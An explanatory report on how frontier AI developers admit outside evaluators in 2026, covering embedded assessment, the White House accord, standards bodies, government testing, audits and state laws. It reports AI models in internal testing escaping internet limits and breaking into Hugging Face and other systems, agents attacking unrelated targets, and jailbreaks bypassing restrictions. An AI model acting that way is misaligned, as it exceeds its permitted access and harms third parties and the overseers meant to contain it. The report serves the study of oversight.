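# Voluntary outside observation of frontier AI developers: confidentiality safeguards and equal treatment across countries

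## What outside observation is and how the 2026 pledges came about

Voluntary outside observation of frontier AI developers is an arrangement in which a company lets people who do not work for it examine its AI models, and sometimes its internal systems and safety practices. In most cases no law requires this. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at the time. In late 2026 that means Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, usually count too.

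The outsiders are called evaluators. Some work for non-profits, of which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) comes up most often in the events of 2026. Among the other non-profits, SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Redwood Research in the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Other evaluators work for commercial firms, such as Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Governments also have evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

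Evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR takes no money from AI companies, though its staff have acknowledged that working with unreleased models, and using the companies' products without paying for all the computing power, gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic thinks funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

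### From testing a model to watching a company

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies the model. The weakness is that the company is evaluating its own work. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that the company's staff have not tried.

Until 2026, developers nearly always gave outside evaluators access through an API, a connection that let the evaluators' programs send tasks to a finished or nearly finished model and collect the answers. The American and British government institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in 2024. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. It fell short of human experts on biology questions. When the testers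 used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, it gave answers it should have withheld.

Outside evaluators can learn useful things about a model by testing it through an API. But developers now use their best models as agents in their own research and safety work, where the models carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Testing through an API cannot show whether anyone at the company would notice an agent doing something nobody had asked for, because that depends on the company.

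Embedded assessment is meant to close that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while the evaluators work in its offices. The standard is the access of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their makers intended. This standard is usually called access parity.

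Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, gives the best idea of what outside observation looks like day to day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. An evaluator could, for example, review how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, one of the areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with. The evaluator could read logs of what the agents did, see which actions the monitoring software flagged as harmful, check whether a person followed up, and ask why if no one did. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent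 chez Anthropic*. Evaluators may also observe a model during training and follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, which they could not do if they saw only the finished product.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture from METR's embedded team. It withholds the architecture because METR may also work for competitors, although Clubic reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

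Other industries already have onsite inspectors, and Charnock and colleagues cite US statutes and regulations on the practice in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Anthropic compares outside observers to bank examiners, who work inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider could. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One major difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, and the bank cannot replace them.

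### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The 2026 pledges grew out of two earlier rounds of voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made commitments at the Biden White House, one of which was to have both insiders and outsiders test their models' security before release. More companies joined that September. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining what levels of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would stay below them, and to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. Neither set of commitments specified how much outsiders should be allowed to see.

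Some signatories already doubted that promises would be enough. In its statement on the Paris summit of early 2025, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans that more than sixteen companies had promised to follow. It also called on governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure the risks, including through third-party evaluators.

The United States kept government testing of AI models voluntary. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, President Trump signed an executive order on testing. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order invites companies to submit their most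 powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the White House had dropped a planned signing in May for fear of slowing American companies. The final order states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

All of these measures concerned models on their way to the public. The events of the following months happened somewhere else.

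### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing got around the limits on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also reported a testing incident. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland mentions an Australian government website among the targets of OpenAI's agents.

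The incidents caused little physical or financial harm, but they unsettled people because the models were still inside their makers' own test environments when the companies' containment and monitoring failed. Outsiders had barely looked at those safeguards, and a better test of the finished product would have come too late. Charnock and colleagues treat the incidents as the clearest evidence for their case. The incidents are good evidence that outsiders had not examined the weak spot, but they do not show that outsiders would have found it in time.

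Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach and that the company had ignored them. If that is right, some of the necessary knowledge was already inside the company. An outside evaluator would have helped by being harder to ignore, which depends a good deal on whom the evaluator may tell.

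### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry should improve model capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the Hugging Face breach had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. He granted that the damage was minimal, but feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He wrote that every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it.

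Amodei's essay sets out a plan in three steps. Companies first admit embedded evaluators, then democratic countries and their companies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and finally governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in sequence, but the order makes sense because competitors have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that they cannot check, and evaluators inside the company can check it. He says the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

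According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the offer included desks, access badges, a view of training and safety procedures, and a right for evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control by Anthropic.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day in a post reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", wrote "we will do the same", and promised details soon. This was a real commitment but a much weaker one than Amodei's, since Altman named no evaluator and gave no duration, while Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that did not commit xAI to anything. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight.

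In remarks reported in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued instead that safety is each company's own responsibility and that a company should not release a product it lacks confidence in. The summer's incidents weaken this argument, because the models that got out had not been released to the public.

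Ough worried instead that such initiatives do not always last. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. But Ough thought Amodei's proposal might last because it could keep legislators from intervening.

Anthropic followed through quickly. It announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September and the METR team four weeks later. Reuters reported that in the negotiations beforehand, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

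### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, not for a more advanced kind. News reports also refer to xAI by its parent's name, SpaceX.

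Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
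4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Trump administration also changed its view of outside evaluation. Its officials had distrusted the leading evaluators, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters tend to favour slower AI development. According to Eastland, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump now called the accord "morally binding", although it has no legal force and its main provisions use the word "should".

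It also had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Semafor, which first reported the story, judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published the commitments that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

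| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for those controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

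The dates add some weight because anyone can now see whether a company has missed one, but the wording is still loose in important places. The board review is only an aim. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could sign a contract on the last day of the year and see no findings until the following autumn. The sequence is also odd, because the auditor must judge whether the controls work, yet the companies have until a month after the hiring deadline to set minimum standards for those controls.

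According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. None of the four layers specifies how much the auditor may see or provides for publishing the auditor's reports, which go to the board committee. The White House announced no means of enforcement, though Trump spoke of naming about ten people to oversee the whole effort.

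In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because an auditor could satisfy the third layer by visiting twice and reading the documents they were given. Such an auditor would have little in common with six embedded evaluators who have badges and logins.

### What "voluntary" means here

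A few legal duties do exist, so NPR's report at the end of September that no law mandates third-party evaluation was slightly too strong. Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the set of requirements that includes the audit itself. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. But companies choose whether to sign the code, and an annual compliance audit does not require them to give an outsider employee-like access. Embedded assessment still depends on the company's consent. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would change this, with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles.

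Until such a measure passes, a developer may decline. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Nadella, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of AMD and Palantir all attended the White House meeting and did not sign. A developer that accepts may still choose its evaluator. Anthropic picked both Accenture and METR, and the accord lets each signatory find its own auditor.

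The developer also negotiates the terms, usually from a stronger position. When OpenAI was about to release its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days, although at least twenty are often necessary under the standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the five days but received only four.

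## Choosing a form of observation and persuading developers to join

SecureBio got only four days with Astra because it was negotiating alone with the model's developer. Other arrangements would weaken the developer's bargaining advantage. An industry body could test every developer's models under the same rules. Government scientists could do the testing, or private auditors could work to a common standard. An international observatory could gather information from many countries.

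| Form | Who observes | Who pays | Who can refuse | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between one developer and one evaluator | An evaluator the developer has picked | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | Either side | What the contract lets the evaluator publish |
| Industry standards body | The body's own testers, or auditors it certifies | Mostly the developers, jointly | Any developer, until a law makes joining compulsory | Probably ratings or a pass mark; nobody has settled this |
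| Government testing by agreement | Government scientists, and intelligence agencies where hacking is concerned | Taxpayers | The developer | What the agency and the developer agree to release; nothing that is classified |
| Audit to a graded standard | Private auditors, commercial or non-profit | Usually the developer | The developer, unless a customer, insurer or law insists | A summary or redacted report that states how much confidence it deserves |
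| International observatory | Staff who answer to many countries | Governments and foundations | Any developer and any country | Incidents, trends and registers of systems, mostly without company secrets |

### One developer, one evaluator

Developers typically show outsiders non-public material under a contract written for the occasion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the terms and that the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

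The main advantage of a contract is speed. Anthropic announced both of its partnerships within five weeks of Amodei's essay, and a standards body or legislature would probably not move that fast. Contracts can also give observers deeper access than other forms do, because a company will show more to people it has chosen and can dismiss.

The developer's power to send evaluators home is also the weakness of contracts. A developer that dislikes the first report can let the contract lapse, and outsiders may never learn why. Contracts also make companies hard to compare, because evaluators may have different levels of access. As a partial remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies commit money and access together for several years, and include unreleased internal systems. A company could then no longer quietly withdraw the money or the access while continuing to provide the other.

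### An industry body on the FINRA model

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a common body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises it. Firms that deal with the public must belong, and FINRA can fine them or expel them.

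The body Hassabis proposes would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. Developers would hand over frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body's testers, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them hidden so nobody could tune a model to pass them. The body might also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

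Industry would provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Submitting a model would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Altman and Nadella were among the industry leaders who praised Hassabis' proposal for an AI standards body, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Amodei wanted a tougher model, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration, with a federal agency that could block a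 release from the first day.

The difference matters because the comparison with FINRA doesn't hold in the voluntary phase. Brokers must join FINRA, and much of its authority comes from that requirement. A body that developers could leave would be funded like FINRA but lack its power over members. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved themselves, and developers who wanted to avoid a compulsory test would have a reason to keep finding fault with the voluntary one.

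Nguyen and colleagues accept the general form and concentrate on what Hassabis left unsettled, beginning with funding. The closest parallel they see is the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The parallel slightly overstates the risk for a pooled fund, because no single developer could take its business elsewhere as a bond issuer could. But the developers together could still underfund the body. FINRA guards against capture by giving public members more board seats than industry members, though critics worry that the public members' interests shift over time.

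Their second worry is that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable spying targets. FINRA does not have this problem, because its examinations do not produce secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. If intelligence agencies take charge of the body for that reason, it could become an arm of those agencies. If they stay away, dangerous abilities could go unexamined until an adversary finds them. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to settle how it will work with the intelligence agencies before it has its first classified finding. It would publish unclassified ratings, give the developer confidential findings, and keep the details of dangerous capabilities classified.

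They would also split the work three ways. Funders outside the AI industry would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools, which would make results from different evaluators comparable. Institutions with a public-interest record would run the evaluations. Their example is RAND, which has long done classified research, paired with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. This addresses the conflict of interest better than adding independent people to a board, but it is harder to set up because someone outside the industry has to fund the definitions.

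The White House was reviewing a proposal based on the FINRA template in July, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen and colleagues. The proposal was developed with the involvement of the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies were going ahead with their own body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

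Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the authority, under that working name, would probably set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) adds that the three companies were still discussing whether the authority should test models itself or only write standards.

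Because it has no federal supervisor, the plan keeps the part of FINRA that serves the industry but lacks the part that reassures everyone else. It could still be useful, since shared standards for incident reports would help even without enforcement, and certified auditors would be better than unvetted ones. Elon Musk has suggested a different approach, in which the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a competitor to handle an unreleased model.

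### Government testing by agreement

Government testers do not depend on fees from the companies they test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute have both relied on agreements with developers, so a company can decline. The two institutes published scores from their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but neither government has promised to publish every result. Prothom Alo reports that people involved in the three companies' plan told The Information that CAISI might lack the money and technical ability to test the most advanced models, though these people were arguing for a body of their own and so had an interest in that view.

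The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second American channel, which runs through the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the development of a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
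2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

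The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against its own insiders. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had wanted the government to have only 14 days.

This scheme has an advantage over any private evaluator because the NSA knows what attackers can do and can test models against that knowledge without publishing it. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and little skill at hacking would not qualify. The order also has no provision for publishing the test results. Like other tests done just before release, these would have come too late for the summer's incidents.

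Lawyers dispute the "voluntary" label more than the order's content. Ropes & Gray (2026) call the order "voluntary in form" and point to the permanent machinery it creates. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) ask whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. That could happen because a developer that skipped the review and then released a model that criminals used for hacking would face awkward questions from the same agencies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, arguing that a Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

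### Audits to a graded standard

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, check developers' safety and security claims against common standards. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole organisation, including the models it uses internally, because a model can do harm even if it is never released to customers. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, which show how much the auditors had to rely on the company's word.

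The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board and senior executives would see everything. An audit would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model. This addresses a problem that Nguyen and colleagues identify with certifying any system that keeps changing.

The developer would usually still pay, so the proposal depends on rules that keep auditors independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also want standard terms that stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals.

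Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* disagrees with that last point. It praises the White House accord for letting companies choose auditors without a government licence, arguing that licensing causes delay and rigidity. That worry is fair while evaluation organisations are so scarce, because a strict licence could leave developers with nobody to hire. But if auditors need no accreditation, a careless developer can hire the least demanding firm and still say it was audited. Accreditation by a body independent of both the developers and the government would meet much of Cato's concern.

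### An international observatory

The four forms so far are mostly national, and their strongest versions are American. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory in a paper for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. It would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the evidence and leaves the decisions to governments. The observatory would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of important AI systems, and would publish regular reports on where the technology is heading. Others have proposed an observatory at the United Nations, which already has an international scientific panel on AI.

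Such an observatory would monitor the field more than any one company. It would not put people in Anthropic's offices, and it could learn about a failure like the Hugging Face breach only if someone reported it. Its strength is legitimacy. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. There is also some support for a wider arrangement. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, and that Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards a day later. A UN body would have the widest membership, but it would have to satisfy governments that trust one another very little, and it could publish only what they were willing to hand over. For now, an observatory would be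 more useful for receiving findings from others than for gathering its own.

### Why developers join and why they stay out

A developer will let outsiders in only if it expects to gain, and one possible gain is trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers, investors, insurers and governments all need a way to check that the safeguards a company advertises exist. They want to turn that need into pressure on developers. If governments required AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks to win public contracts, insurers would have a reason to ask for an audit before setting a price. Governments could also require audits directly when they buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces. This pressure is currently weak, so a developer that joins for the sake of its customers is mostly betting on what they will want later.

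Evaluators may also find faults while they are still easy to fix. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices that nobody follows up on alerts from the company's monitoring software. The company can fix that in a week. If it discovers the problem only after its agents have broken into another organisation, it must also deal with the incident, an investigation and angry customers. This is the best reason to join, because the company benefits even if nobody else notices that it is taking part.

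Developers may also hope to head off a law, as Ough thought Amodei's proposal might do. *Incumbent Advantage*, on the blog AI Central, suggests more harshly that the accord's signatories hope to write the law themselves. The accord says its measures may one day make sense as laws and regulations, and the signatories already have most of the machinery such laws would require, while smaller rivals would have to build it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has also warned that companies might use safety to build a "moat" against competitors. These suspicions are probably partly right. But both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, and a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would have been better off opposing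 it.

Developers' reasons to decline observation are more immediate than their reasons to accept it. Each outsider with a login is another person who could leak a secret or lose a laptop. Competitors could quote an adverse finding, and anyone who later sues the company could use it as evidence.

Joining also creates legal exposure, which under current law gives a cautious lawyer a decent argument for advising a company to stay out. The Cato Institute observes that the FTC can step in if a company breaks a public commitment. A company can avoid this risk by making no commitment. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is likely to compel testimony and documents. AI Central adds that the agency also plans to question METR, because METR audited several of the incidents.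 If that is right, bringing in an evaluator also creates a second set of files for investigators to demand.

### An illustration from economics

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of a well-known argument that keeping quiet should not work for sellers. If buyers know that a seller can prove how good its product is, they will suspect that a silent seller has something to hide. The best sellers then provide proof to avoid that suspicion. This makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, so the best of those provide proof too, and so on. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that proof was free, but Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia soon added a cost, which matters a great deal for AI developers.

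In a hypothetical example, four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. Each knows its own score, but outsiders do not. Admitting an evaluator reveals a developer's score to outsiders, but it also imposes a burden that the developer considers equivalent to losing 15 points. Outsiders assume that any developer without an evaluator has the average score of all developers without one. Each developer chooses the option that leaves it better off.

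At the start nobody has joined, so outsiders credit all four developers with the average, 60. The best developer joins because that gives it 90 − 15 = 75. The average of the remaining three is then 50, so the developer with 70 joins too, getting 70 − 15 = 55. It would not have joined at the start, when staying out was worth 60. The average of the last two is 40. The developer with 50 would get only 35 by joining, so it stays out, and the weakest has even less reason to join, so the process stops with two developers inside.

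If the cost falls to 5, the same steps go further.

| Still outside | Quality that outsiders assume | Does the best of them join at a cost of 15? | At a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | Yes, 75 is more than 60 | Yes, 85 is more than 60 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | Yes, 55 is more than 50 | Yes, 65 is more than 50 |
| 50, 30 | 40 | No, 35 is less than 40 | Yes, 45 is more than 40 |
| 30 | 30 | The process has already stopped | No, 25 is less than 30 |

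If the cost is 5, three developers join, and outsiders can work out the quality of the fourth because it is the only one that didn't. If the cost is 15, a better developer stays out along with the weakest, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. They therefore credit the weakest with a quality of 40 when its real quality is 30.

A developer joins when its quality exceeds the average of those still outside, itself included, by more than the burden of joining. Here the gaps are 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, from the best developer to the worst. Two developers join if the burden is between 10 and 20 points, and none join if it is above 30. Reducing the burden, for example with a standard contract or a promise of legal protection, should therefore bring in companies from the middle of the field. It would never bring in the worst developer, because its gap is zero and any burden exceeds that.

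Real markets differ from this one in several ways, most of which help the companies that stay out. The argument holds only if outsiders notice that a company has not joined and think less of it for that. It would be hard to show that Amazon or Microsoft lost a customer by not signing the accord. Most buyers do not know which companies have evaluators, and a company can have respectable reasons for declining, including legal ones.

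Joining also has to reveal a developer's true quality, and often it does not. Nguyen and colleagues point out that frontier assessment has no settled science, that models soon outgrow the benchmarks, and that published results often leave out their uncertainty. A developer that chooses its own auditor and controls the report can join and still reveal very little. A company with a quality of 30 could then pass for a 70 by paying for a lenient audit, and careful companies would gain nothing from paying for a thorough one. This is a serious problem for the accord, under which six companies of possibly very different quality have made the same promise.

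The illustration also assumes that developers know their own quality. The summer's incidents suggest that they know it only roughly, since several companies wrongly thought their test environments were sealed. A responsible company might invite evaluators to find out, while a nervous one might prefer not to have the answer in writing.

The reward is the least realistic assumption. It supposes that the four developers care only about what outsiders think of them, and that outsiders care about safety for its own sake. Real customers pay for a model that does their work. If that model one day helps someone attack a power grid, most of the people harmed will never have bought anything from its developer, so their losses will hardly affect the price. Even if every other assumption held, everyone would learn which developer was worst, but market pressure would not stop it from carrying on.

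### Where the voluntary zone ends

California was the first American state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It does not require them to hire outside evaluators, but their reports on new models must say how far third-party evaluators took part. This somewhat strengthens the argument from silence, because readers can now see when no outside evaluator was involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation.

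Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its annual audits start a year later. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The audits cover a company's internal controls as well as its compliance with the law. The auditor must describe every departure from the rules and recommend improvements.

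Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A company that fails to have the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. California and New York, which has a similar law, do not require such an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

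The fines are small for companies of this size. The developer also writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks mainly that it followed the law and did what it promised in the framework, so a developer that promises little could do well in the audit. The trade group Chamber of Progress complained that the audits were "all liability and no standards", and it had a point about the standards. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there are no agreed standards yet for the safety of AI models. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to agree on some, and proposals like the one from Brundage and colleagues would give them a place to start.

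The federal government might still have blocked state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces a year of attempts, beginning with an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. With Democrats about to take control of Congress, the Illinois audits look less likely to be blocked than they did in the summer.

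The European Union gets a similar result in a different way. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes not from the Act itself but from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code exempts signatories whose models are similar to ones already shown to be safe, and those that searched early for an evaluator and found nobody suitable. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

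Australia plans a stricter regime. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans to require every frontier company operating there to allow independent evaluation of its models, with a new regulator to enforce the requirement. The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into a government health website. There is no draft law yet.

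### Whether participation should be optional

The case for compulsory observation is that the victims of a catastrophe would have had no say in whether the developer let anyone check its work. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the four developers in the illustration were real, the one that never joined, with a quality of 30, would be the one that most needed watching.

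Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), says that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless someone makes the companies fix what the testers find. She also wants clear channels for telling the right outsiders about a failed test. Without these, she expects evaluation to become a box-ticking exercise, as she says it has at times in finance and aviation.

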